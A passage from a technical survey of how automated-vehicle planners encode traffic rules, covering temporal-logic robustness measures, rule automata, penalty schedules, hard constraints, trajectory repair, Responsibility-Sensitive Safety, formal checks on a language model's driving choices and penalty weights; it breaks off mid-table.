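Temporal logic offers a more systematic way to measure violations than inventing a separate measure for every rule, because the measure can be derived from the structure of the rule's formula. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed giving formulas of metric temporal logic many possible values instead of just true and false. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, introduced the STL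 versions that planners now commonly start from.

The number is called *robustness*. It is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin. The calculation starts from the predicates. Each has the form $p(y,k) \ge 0$, where $y$ is the trajectory and $k$ the time step. For a limit of 45 km/h, $p$ is 45 minus the current speed. The robustness $\eta$ of a longer formula follows from that of its parts:

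| Formula | Robustness at step $k$ |
|---|---|
| predicate | $p(y,k)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\eta^{\varphi}(y,k)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $\min(\eta^{\varphi}(y,k),\ \eta^{\psi}(y,k))$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $\max(\eta^{\varphi}(y,k),\ \eta^{\psi}(y,k))$ |
| always $\varphi$ | minimum of $\eta^{\varphi}$ over the interval |
| eventually $\varphi$ | maximum of $\eta^{\varphi}$ over the interval |
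| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | $\max_{k'} \min\big(\eta^{\psi}(y,k'),\ \min_{k \le k'' < k'} \eta^{\varphi}(y,k'')\big)$ |

A car that drives at 43, 47, 52 and 44 km/h in four successive steps has margins of 2, −2, −7 and 1 km/h to a 45 km/h limit. The robustness of "always below 45" is the smallest of these, −7. The robustness of "eventually below 45" is the largest, 2. For "if A then B", the robustness is the larger of $-\eta^{A}$ and $\eta^{B}$.

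To turn this into a cost, Halder and colleagues keep only the negative part:

$$c_\varphi(y) = -\min(0,\ \eta^{\varphi}(y,0))$$

The car above gets a penalty of 7 for breaking the speed limit. A car that keeps the limit gets zero, whether it drives at 44 km/h or at 20, so driving more slowly than the limit doesn't reduce the penalty further. Robustness can also serve as a training reward, as in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025).

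Minimum and maximum operations ignore units. Suppose a formula requires a vehicle to stay below the speed limit and keep its distance, and the vehicle is 5 km/h too fast and 2 metres too close. The robustness is the minimum of −5 and −2, so the speed violation determines it. With speed in metres per second, the excess would be 1.4 and the robustness would be −2, set by the distance violation. Halder and colleagues tune the scale of each rule by hand and leave automatic normalisation to future work. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) divides each violation by a physical scale chosen for the rule, such as half a metre for collisions.

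A margin in metres is also a poor measure of how easily a vehicle could lose that margin. A skidding car could lose a metre of clearance far more easily than a parked one. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) therefore bases the robustness of a predicate on predictions of how the vehicles will move.

### Why the worst moment is not enough

The robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment of the trajectory. Halder and colleagues point out that the lane rule therefore gives the same score to two of their trajectories on the blocked street. Both pass the car and reach equally far over the line, but only one returns to the lane afterward.

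An invented example shows the problem and the alternatives. Two vehicles each follow a 15-second plan in one-second steps, which makes 16 moments including the start. The first vehicle is over the line by 1, 2, 2 and 1 metres at seconds 6 to 9, and back in its lane from second 10. The second is over by 1 metre at second 6 and by 2 metres from second 7 to the end.

| Cost of leaving the lane | Returns | Stays out |
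|---|---|---|
| Greatest departure (standard robustness) | 2 | 2 |
| Further seconds outside after the first | 3 | 9 |
| Share of moments outside | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Average departure | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| Space-left-time, with $w = 15$ | 4 | 11 |

The problem gets worse when the vehicle replans after crossing the line. If it is already 2 metres out, every trajectory from there has a greatest departure of at least 2 metres. Returning at once and staying 2 metres out for the whole plan then score the same, so the lane rule no longer favours returning to the lane. Halder and colleagues found this when they drew 21 trajectories by hand and scored them at two points in an overtaking manoeuvre. At the later point, all the trajectories that turned back towards the lane had the same standard robustness.

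Measuring only time has the opposite defect, since it ignores how far the vehicle breaks a rule. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) credits Donzé and Maler with the first attempt at a time-based measure, and Halder and colleagues tested several versions. In a simulated intersection where the vehicle had to make way for an ambulance, one version counted how long the vehicle was out of its lane but not how far. Under that version, the vehicle left the road and never returned to its lane.

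Their own measure, *space-left-time robustness*, combines the two inside each predicate:

$$\varrho(y,k) = \operatorname{sgn}(p(y,k))\ \max_{\tau}\left(w\,\frac{\tau}{K} + |p(y,k+\tau)|\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps in the plan, and $\tau$ runs over the steps for which the predicate keeps the truth value it has at step $k$. For the vehicle that stays out, the largest sum comes at the end of the plan, where nine further steps add $15/15 = 1$ each to a departure of 2 metres. The "always" operator then takes the minimum as before, which gives −11. In the ambulance scenario, the vehicle using this measure moved aside quickly and had returned to its lane for good after 45 of 70 planning cycles.

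The weight $w$ sets the relative importance of distance and time. It is again picked by hand, though it applies only within a single rule. Halder and colleagues call it easy to tune. In their traffic experiments, $w$ is 15 for every rule and a step lasts a fifth of a second. An extra fifth of a second outside the lane therefore counts as much as an extra metre over the line, which seems to give time a lot of weight.

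The formula also measures only unbroken stretches of violation. A vehicle that leaves its lane twice, for four seconds each time, scores no worse than one that leaves it once for four seconds, and a brief return to the lane in the middle of a long departure roughly halves the time-dependent part of the cost.

An average over the whole plan would count both departures. Several published measures replace the minimum with some kind of mean, and two of them separated the manoeuvres on the 21 trajectories about as well as space-left-time did. Halder and colleagues object that averaging can understate violations in compound formulas. If two requirements are joined by "and", one violated by 100 and the other satisfied with a margin of 0.1, the standard minimum is −100, but the averaging measure they examine counts the satisfied part as zero and returns −50. By the same arithmetic, joining the violated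 requirement to nine satisfied ones would bring the result down to −10, so the same violation would look less serious in a rule written with more clauses.

Computing time hardly matters when choosing between the two measures. Evaluating the lane rule takes 1.6 microseconds per trajectory with space-left-time and 0.9 with standard robustness, while a whole planning cycle takes more than 350 milliseconds with either.

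### Rules that need memory

Two cars cross a stop line at the same position and speed, but only one came to a full stop first. A planner that scores each state by itself can't tell which car broke the law, so it needs some record of the past.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, keep that record in a *finite automaton*, which has states and transitions but no clocks. An automaton for the stop sign could have these transitions:

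| State | Event | Next state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| has not stopped | stands still at the line | has stopped | 0 |
| has not stopped | crosses the line | has not stopped | $\omega$ |
| has stopped | crosses the line | has not stopped | 0 |

Crossing the line always resets the state to "has not stopped", so a proper stop at one sign doesn't count at the next, whereas it did in the German formula with an unlimited "once".

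Esterle and colleagues' planner grows a tree of possible action sequences and simulates how each continues. Each node stores the traffic scene and the current state of every rule's automaton. At each new branch, the planner updates each automaton with one transition and computes the penalty from only the stored state and the latest event. This avoids rereading the whole sequence to check each rule, which would slow the search.

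How often a penalty applies depends on the kind of breach. Running a red light is a single event, whereas driving on the wrong side of a line continues for as long as the vehicle stays there. An earlier planner by Reyes Castro and colleagues also put penalties on transitions, but Esterle and colleagues note that it couldn't distinguish one-off penalties from accumulating ones. Once a trajectory has broken an "always" formula, nothing later can repair it, so the automaton translated from that formula stays in a dead end and doesn't register further violations. Esterle and colleagues reset the automaton to its initial state after each violation, so a car that overtakes on the right three times is penalized three times. For an "eventually" formula, the penalty applies once, at the end of the planning horizon, if the required event hasn't happened.

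A one-off penalty for crossing a solid line would have the same problem as measuring only the worst moment, because a vehicle that had already incurred it would have no reason to return. A penalty that accumulates at each time step gives the vehicle a reason to return, but the total depends on the length of the step. Six seconds of speeding adds up to a penalty of $6\omega$ with one-second steps and $30\omega$ with 0.2-second steps. Esterle and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Multiplying the penalty by the step length would seem to solve it for continuing breaches, but would be wrong for one-off events.

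They tested the planner in simulated merging traffic, with starting positions from real recordings. German drivers must merge like a zipper where a lane ends, letting in one car at a time. Planners with no penalty for breaking this rule broke it in about a quarter of the runs or somewhat fewer. With penalties for both zipper merging and safe distance, no run broke the zipper rule, and most kept a safe distance. Good driving in general evidently didn't produce zipper merging. But the other cars behaved exactly as the planner predicted. The test also used the same automata to plan and to score the runs, so it couldn't reveal a badly written rule.

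*Reward machines* apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward machine as an automaton that outputs a numerical reward at every transition. In the paper's driving example, a vehicle crosses a residential area with priority roads, where it must not stop at intersections, and ordinary roads, where it must stop for exactly one time unit. The machine has four states: driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, standing at an intersection, and having broken a rule. The vehicle earns a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination without breaking a rule.

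The vehicle didn't know this machine in advance and had to infer it from the rewards it received. It learned the best policy within 100,000 training steps, while two standard methods were still earning almost no reward after as many as two million. But the fourth state has no exit, so after one missed stop the vehicle earns nothing whatever it does and has no further reason to obey any rule. The reward is then as uninformative as the binary speed limit. A designer who expects occasional breaches would need to add a penalty and a transition out of that state.

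### Penalty points

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, give a simulated self-driving car a schedule of graded penalties, similar to the points on a driving licence. They offer the scale only as an illustration and would leave the real values to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

| Breach | Points |
|---|---|
| Exceeding a limit below 55 mph by more than 5 but less than 10 mph | 1 |
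| Exceeding it by 10 to 19 mph | 2 |
| Exceeding it by 20 mph or more | 3 |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 2 |
| Crossing on red, or entering a "Do not enter" road | 3 |

The planning software adds up the penalties for every rule the car would break at each step of its plan. A step usually covers one stretch of road, so breaking a rule along a long stretch adds no more to the total than breaking it along a short one. The software also records the rule and time for each penalty, so that someone can later check what the car did and how its total penalty was reached.

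In one scenario, the car has to cross a small town where a school bus has stopped on one of the roads. Under normal settings, it minimizes points first and time second, and finds a route with no points that takes 67 time units, including a wait for the bus. In an emergency, it minimizes time first and points second, so it takes a "Do not enter" road and speeds on all four stretches. This route adds up to 15 points and takes 30 time units. An older version of the framework minimized only the number of steps in an emergency plan, and did not distinguish between driving slightly fast and very fast.

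The schedule helps the car find the least serious breach that serves its goal, but a human controller decides whether the goal justifies a breach, and declares the emergency if it does. After that, the car will accept any number of points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan also describe a more moderate setting, in which the controller sets a latest arrival time and the car looks for the plan with the fewest points that meets it.

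Bands usefully ignore trivial differences. Halder and colleagues use them too, reasoning that exceeding a limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h is practically the same, while 10 km/h is much worse. But all violations within the top band count the same, however large. In another of Tummala and Inclezan's emergencies, the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25. Nothing in their model favours slowing to 65 mph, because the car would incur the same 3 points and the model assigns the same travel time to every speed above 55.

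Other schedules avoid or worsen this. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, the cost is close to the square of the scaled violation, so doubling a serious violation roughly quadruples its cost, and there is no top band. In *OVPD* (2026), a dataset for testing automated driving on Chinese urban roads, a vehicle starts each scenario with 10 points for compliance and loses one per violation, whatever the type, until none are left. This score is easy to audit, but a planner built to maximise it would treat all violations alike and give no weight to any after the tenth.

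Points can also let the car trade off something that the designer doesn't want it to trade at all. Tummala and Inclezan first set the penalty for failing to stop for pedestrians at 3 points, the same as for running a red light. They raised it to 50, but even that wouldn't stop a car that puts time first, so they added a hard constraint that excludes every plan with such a penalty. The car that drove at 85 mph then stopped for the people crossing at the end of that road, whereas the older version drove on. For dilemmas in which every available plan would harm someone, they suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimize the number of harmful actions.

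## Enforcing rules as hard limits on the trajectory

To enforce a rule as a hard constraint, the planner discards every trajectory whose violation is above zero and picks the remaining one that minimises the objective function. This is easy for a speed limit. A plan with 15 steps contains 15 speeds, so "always below 45 km/h" becomes 15 inequalities in the optimisation problem. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* gives a minimum following distance as another rule of this type. Joining rules with "and" only adds more inequalities. If all the inequalities are linear and the objective function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minimum worse than the global one), standard solvers find the best trajectory quickly.

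The difficulty comes from the word "or", which is hidden in every "if … then" rule.

### Switching a condition on

Suppose the blocked street is in Britain, where the vehicle may pass. Traffic there keeps to the left, so the vehicle passes on the right. The rear of the broken-down car is 50 metres ahead, and the vehicle must move at least 3 metres to the right to clear it. If $s$ is the distance along the lane and $d$ the distance to the right, then until the vehicle is past the car, every step of the plan must satisfy $s \le 50$ or $d \ge 3$. A solver that expects a list of inequalities, all of which must hold, can't use this as it stands. The usual remedy is a *binary variable* $z$, which is either 0 or 1, and a large constant, here 100:

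$$s \le 50 + 100z \qquad\qquad d \ge 3 - 100(1-z)$$

With $z=0$, the vehicle must stay behind the car, and the second inequality becomes $d \ge -97$, which excludes nothing. With $z=1$, the vehicle must be at least 3 metres to the right, and the first inequality becomes $s \le 150$, which is further than the vehicle can drive within the plan. The solver chooses $z$ together with the trajectory. A problem that mixes binary and continuous variables is a *mixed-integer programme*.

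Longer formulas need more of these variables. *Motion Planning with Metric Temporal Logic Using Reachability Analysis and Hybrid Zonotopes* (Thompson, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives a variable the value 1 at each step where a condition holds. "Eventually" means the variables in the interval add up to at least 1, and "always" means they add up to the number of steps. For nested formulas, the standard method described in Kurtz and Lin's *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (2021) adds a variable for each part of the formula, which can be 1 only if that part holds. The planner then requires the variable for the whole formula to be 1.

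In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. One variable per step gives 32,768 combinations for 15 steps and about a quadrillion for 50. To avoid trying them all, solvers first let each $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy problem and a lower limit on the cost. Then they fix the variables one at a time and drop any branch whose lower limit exceeds the cost of the best plan found so far. But with $z=0.5$, the two inequalities above become $s \le 100$ and $d \ge -47$, so the vehicle may drive through the broken-down car. The lower limit is then far too low, and the solver can drop few branches. A smaller constant helps, as long as it is large enough to switch the condition off.

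Using fewer binary variables also helps. A common encoding uses one for every predicate at every step. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) presents an encoding that needs only $\lceil \log_2(N+1) \rceil$ for a choice between $N$ options, so "back in the lane at one of the next 15 steps" takes 4 variables instead of 15. Thompson and colleagues compared their method with this one on a puzzle in which a robot collects keys to open doors, and required each solver to come within 1% of the best possible plan.

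| Steps in the plan | Kurtz and Lin | Thompson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.63 s | 0.88 s |
| 40 | 31.7 s | 34.8 s |
| 50 | 2,697 s | 112 s |

Doubling the length of the plan raised the older method's solving time from under a second to 45 minutes. The puzzle is not a driving task, and a driving planner can often manage with 15 to 50 steps and an imperfect plan, but it has to replan several times a second. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) concluded that real-time use was limited to small systems, and the newer figures suggest that long plans with many either-or conditions still take too long to compute in a moving car.

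### Removing the illegal regions first

Another approach computes where the vehicle can lawfully be before searching for a trajectory. The *reachable set* at a given step contains every state the vehicle could be in at that step without having hit anything or broken a rule. The software computes each set from the previous one by applying every possible acceleration and removing the states that collide or break a rule.

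Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s², and faces a red light with a stop line 14 metres ahead. After one second it can be anywhere from 7 to 13 metres along the road. After two seconds it could be anywhere from 8.3 to 32 metres along without the rule, which removes every position beyond 14. If the line were only 8 metres ahead, the rule would remove all the positions reachable after two seconds, which proves that the vehicle can't stop in time.

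Exact reachable sets take too long to compute, so the software uses somewhat larger sets of a simpler shape. If such a set is empty, no lawful trajectory exists, given the model and the predictions. There may be no lawful trajectory even if the set is not empty, because the approximation may have added all the states in it.

The remaining region can consist of separate pieces, such as one behind the broken-down car and one beside it. A *driving corridor* is a connected sequence of pieces, one for each step. Choosing a corridor replaces the either-or choice that the binary variables encoded before. Inside the corridor, the rules are upper and lower bounds on position and speed, and the planning problem that remains is convex.

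### Repairing a trajectory that breaks a rule

Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, leave the ordinary planner as it is and correct its output. A monitor checks each planned trajectory against the German motorway and intersection formulas. If it finds a breach, the repair goes as follows:

1. A logic solver picks a way of satisfying the broken rule. The stop-sign formula has five, including staying behind the line and having already stopped for three seconds. The solver starts with the conditions that seem easiest to change, judging by their robustness.
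2. The software estimates the latest step at which the vehicle can still leave the original plan and comply, by testing a few extreme manoeuvres such as full braking and full steering.
3. It computes the reachable sets from that step, chooses a corridor and optimises a trajectory inside it.
4. The monitor checks the result. If the repair failed, the solver rules out that option and tries another.

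In one recording, the original trajectory crossed a stop line after 3 seconds without stopping. The solver's first choice was unusable because it required changing the vehicle's past. Its second choice was to stay behind the line. The repaired trajectory followed the original plan for the first 2.4 seconds and then braked.

Lin and colleagues compared repair with two methods that replan the whole trajectory, a mixed-integer programme and a sampling planner. The sampling planner generates many candidate trajectories and checks them in order of cost. Each of the times below is for a single example, while the success rates come from 150 recorded scenarios.

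| Rule broken | Repair | Mixed-integer | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 127 ms, 98.5% | 1,708 ms, 97.7% | 1,408 ms, 98.4% |
| Stop line | 88 ms, 98.9% | 699 ms, 69.7% | 218 ms, 67.0% |
| Priority at an intersection | 193 ms, 75.0% | 2,401 ms, 33.3% | 1,812 ms, 32.4% |

Repair took 114 ms on average and less than 200 ms in over 96% of cases. It became faster as a collision came closer, because fewer states were left to examine. The sampling planner became slower. In the priority example, the sampling planner's first 270 candidates all failed, and it needed 5,508 to find one that complied.

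The mixed-integer results are partly due to how the researchers set up the comparison. The method needs conditions with convex shapes, so they replaced the area where two vehicles' lanes cross with a larger box enclosing it. In most of the priority cases, the box left the vehicle no lawful trajectory. A finer approximation would presumably succeed more often but need more binary variables.

Repair also relies on approximations. The logic solver treats "always (A or B)" as "always A, or always B", which is stricter. For example, when passing a stopped car, "always behind it or beside it" would become "always behind it, or always beside it", so a vehicle that starts behind the car could never pull out. Lin and colleagues soften this by dropping the requirement between the step where the vehicle leaves the old plan and the step where the old plan broke the rule. They still list the stricter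 reading as a cause of failed repairs, along with oversized reachable sets and recordings that start in situations where the vehicle can't avoid breaking a rule. A repaired trajectory may also be worse than the best new one because it keeps part of the old plan.

They also tested repair in a Volkswagen van whose ordinary planner did not account for the formalised rules. The van stopped at a marked line but waited about 5 seconds instead of the required 3, because processing the sensor data slowed the software.

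### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* limits the command that the vehicle carries out now, so the software doesn't have to search through whole trajectories. The engineer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive wherever the vehicle is allowed to be. At every moment the command must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

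For a rule that requires a gap of 1.5 seconds to the car ahead, $h$ could be $D - 1.5v$, with $D$ for the gap in metres and $v$ for the vehicle's speed. If $v_o$ is the speed of the car ahead and $a$ the vehicle's acceleration, the condition becomes

$$a \le \frac{v_o - v + \alpha(D - 1.5v)}{1.5}$$

If both cars drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 36 metres, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 30 metres it may not accelerate. The limit is one linear inequality, so a small optimisation can find the permitted command closest to the planner's original command.

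The method guarantees the rule only if a permitted command always exists. If the gap is 30 metres and the car ahead has slowed to 5 m/s, the inequality requires braking at 10 m/s², which may be more than the vehicle can manage. In that case, $h$ was a bad choice because it ignored braking distance. Mehdipour and colleagues relate barrier functions to *control invariant sets*, sets of states that the vehicle can always stay inside. Lin and colleagues think the difficulty of finding such sets keeps barrier functions from extending easily to complex rules. A duty to stop for three seconds before crossing a line is harder to express this way than a following distance.

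### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives a following distance that takes braking into account. The distance is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as an alternative to proving safety by driving enough test miles. Showing that a vehicle causes at most one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

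RSS is meant to ensure that the vehicle never causes an accident. It can't guarantee that the vehicle will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it. The model turns five principles into formulas: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

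For the first principle, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{accel})^2}{2a_{brake,r}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{brake,f}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. Its greatest acceleration during that time is $a_{accel}$, and $a_{brake,r}$ is the least braking it promises afterwards. The hardest braking it expects from the front car is $a_{brake,f}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

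Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. The German safe-distance formula, which assumes no acceleration during the reaction time, gives 35 metres with the same values.

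When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate by at most $a_{accel}$ during the response time, and must then brake by at least $a_{brake,r}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. The gap is safe at the start, and each time it becomes unsafe, the proper response restores a safe gap or brings the rear car to a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that no collisions occur along the road using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion.

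When several cars are nearby, the vehicle computes an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. This works because no proper response in this basic model requires a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, its duties could conflict, and the software would have to consider all the cars together.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed braking values. If the rear car were guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, about 13 metres would be enough. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that was 40.4 metres behind and brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it. Assuming infinitely hard braking by the front car would rule this out, but it would raise the required distance to 65 metres and treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore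 want regulators to set the values. A Chinese industry alliance has approved a standard based on RSS, according to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page.

The fifth principle can override other traffic rules. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle must swerve into the next lane if that avoids the crash without causing another, even though swerving breaks a rule about lane lines. The principle doesn't apply on the blocked street, because a vehicle waiting behind a broken-down car isn't about to crash.

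### Checking a language model's decisions

A hard limit can also filter decisions from a system that nobody can verify directly. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) describe a framework in which a language model receives a description of the traffic scene and returns three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow the lane", ranked from best to worst. The framework translates each pair into a temporal formula, adds the formalised traffic rules and computes the reachable sets. It accepts the first pair for which the set never becomes empty. If all three fail, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory to a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.

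The researchers tested SanDRA in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, a language-model driver without such a check. These results are from 30 runs of 30 steps each, in dense traffic on four lanes. "Single" means SanDRA predicted one likely path for each other vehicle, and "all" means it allowed for every movement those vehicles could make within assumed limits.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps that kept all three rules | Distance | Fail-safe steps |
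|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, single, no rules | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, single, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all, no rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Adding the rules reduced the distance driven by about a fifth, even when SanDRA allowed for every movement. The vehicle still broke at least one rule in almost a third of the steps, although the rules were meant to be hard constraints. Most runs began with the vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it was breaking a rule before it made any decision, and it often braked unnecessarily later.

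The verification took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o and 0.67 seconds for a small model running locally. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for either model's answer. The language model therefore helps choose the best lawful action but doesn't save time. A newer model would probably rank the actions better, but the verification is what guarantees that the chosen action is lawful.

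### What the guarantee rests on

All these guarantees are conditional. The software can keep the vehicle clear of only the obstacles and road markings it knows about. Zoox's recall listed mislabelled double-parked vehicles as one cause of unnecessary line crossings, and a verified planner given the same wrong label would produce a plan that is correct only for the mislabelled scene. The guarantees also require the vehicle to brake as hard as its model assumes, which it may not be able to do on ice.

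How SanDRA predicts other vehicles' movements matters as much. When it enforced the rules but predicted only each vehicle's most likely path, it still crashed in one of the 30 runs in dense traffic, because a vehicle can leave that path. Accounting for every possible movement prevented all collisions, as long as the other drivers stayed within the assumed limits. But SanDRA uses these wider predictions only to avoid collisions. It checks the traffic rules against the most likely path alone, so its guarantee of following the rules is weaker than its guarantee of avoiding collisions.

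A plan also covers only a few seconds, so a vehicle can obey every rule until the plan ends and then be unable to avoid a crash. To prevent this, the vehicle adopts a new plan only if a fail-safe trajectory continues from it. Otherwise, it follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

### The blocked street

In Maryland, the planner faces three requirements on the blocked street: avoid a collision, stay in the lane and eventually make progress. The broken-down car rules out trajectories that drive straight on, the solid line rules out those that pass, and the progress requirement rules out those that wait. The reachable set is therefore empty, so the vehicle falls back on its fail-safe trajectory and stops. Every later planning cycle has the same result until somebody tows the broken-down car away. Moving progress from the constraints to the cost function would give the problem a solution,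 but the vehicle would still wait.

SanDRA reports a similar conflict in a recorded German street scene. The vehicle was approaching an intersection at 7.7 m/s, and slowing down in its lane was safe. With the traffic rules added, the vehicle could no longer keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids, so the reachable set became empty and the vehicle stopped.

One reply is that the vehicle should stop when it has no legal way to proceed. Stopping keeps the guarantee against collisions and lets a person decide whether to break a rule. This works well when the conflict lasts a few seconds, but on the blocked street the stopped vehicle becomes a second obstacle, and identical vehicles would queue behind it.

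The other reply is to let the constraint give way by a measured amount. A *slack variable* $\xi_k \ge 0$ records how far the vehicle exceeds a limit at step $k$. If the vehicle may reach at most 2 metres to the left of its path, the constraint becomes

$$d_k \le 2 + \xi_k$$

and the planner adds $\lambda \sum_k \xi_k$ to the cost, where $\lambda$ is the price of each metre at each step. Suppose waiting costs 40 in delay, and passing costs 10 but takes the vehicle 1.5 metres over the limit for 16 steps. The slack then adds up to 24, and passing costs $10 + 24\lambda$. The vehicle passes if $\lambda$ is below 1.25 and waits if it is higher.

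For this pair of trajectories, penalizing slack is equivalent to the weighted penalty. But an engineer can also cap the slack. With $\xi_k \le 2$, the vehicle may never go more than 2 metres over the limit, however long the delay. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the planner uses no slack whenever some trajectory obeys the rule, a property known as an exact penalty.

If progress remains a hard constraint, the vehicle crosses the line even if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is a million, because waiting is inadmissible and every remaining trajectory crosses. If the engineer gives the slack to progress instead and keeps the lane rule hard, the vehicle waits at any penalty weight. Choosing which constraints get slack therefore ranks them, even if the engineer didn't intend to set priorities.

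## When a weighted penalty gives the same plan as a constraint

A weighted sum needs a penalty weight for each breach, just as a limit with slack needs one for the slack, but the weighted sum is usually easier to solve. In some problems, the right weights give exactly the plan that a limit would give. In others, no choice of weights gives that plan, and the blocked street can be one of these problems.

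### When the right weight exists

The *Lagrangian* links the weighted sum to the constrained problem. It adds each constraint to the main cost at a price:

$$L(\tau,\lambda) = C_0(\tau) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(C_i(\tau) - d_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, the amount that one unit of $C_i$ adds to the Lagrangian. When the multipliers are fixed, the terms $\lambda_i d_i$ are the same for every trajectory, so the trajectory that minimises the Lagrangian also minimises the weighted sum with $w_i = \lambda_i$.

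Suppose a vehicle is passing a row of parked vans and can go faster the more room it leaves beside them. Going $x$ metres over the centre line, for $x$ between 0 and 3, costs it $5(3-x)^2$ seconds of delay. With a limit of 1 metre, the vehicle goes exactly 1 metre over and loses 20 seconds. A planner that has no limit but a weight of $w$ seconds per metre minimises

$$5(3-x)^2 + wx$$

which is lowest at $x = 3 - w/10$. With $w = 20$, it also goes 1 metre over. The multiplier of 20 measures what the limit costs, too. Relaxing the limit from 1 metre to 1.1 would save 1.95 seconds, or nearly 20 seconds per metre.

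Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the general result in *Position*. If the cost, the constraints and the set of possible plans are all convex, and suitable multipliers exist, the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum that uses those multipliers as weights. It may not be the only minimiser. For example, if the delay beside the vans were $45 - 15x$, a weight of 15 would make every value of $x$ equally good, and the planner could pick any of them.

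Even in a convex problem, the weight that gives the same plan as a constraint depends on the scene. Suppose a queue behind the vehicle doubles the delay term in the objective. With the weight still at 20, the planner minimises $10(3-x)^2 + 20x$ and goes 2 metres over the line. Keeping it to 1 metre would now take a weight of 40, whereas a planner with a 1-metre limit would need no adjustment.

The Lagrangian can also be used to test whether a weight can work. For any nonnegative weights, its minimum is at most the cost of the best admissible trajectory, because $C_i - d_i$ is never positive for an admissible trajectory. The *dual problem* is to find the weights that make this lower bound as high as possible. In convex problems the highest bound normally equals the cost of the best admissible trajectory, as it does in the van example, where $\lambda = 20$ gives a bound of 20 seconds. If the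 highest bound is below that cost, no fixed weights reproduce the constrained solution.

### Three trajectories and a limit of one metre

Suppose the vehicle on the blocked street may go up to 1 metre over the line, and the planner can choose from three trajectories. The last three columns show the weighted sum for different weights, which are in seconds per metre.

| Trajectory | Delay | Over the line | $w=15$ | $w=25$ | $w=35$ |
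|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 s | 0 m | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pass closely | 45 s | 0.8 m | 57 | 65 | 73 |
| Pass widely | 5 s | 2 m | 35 | 55 | 75 |

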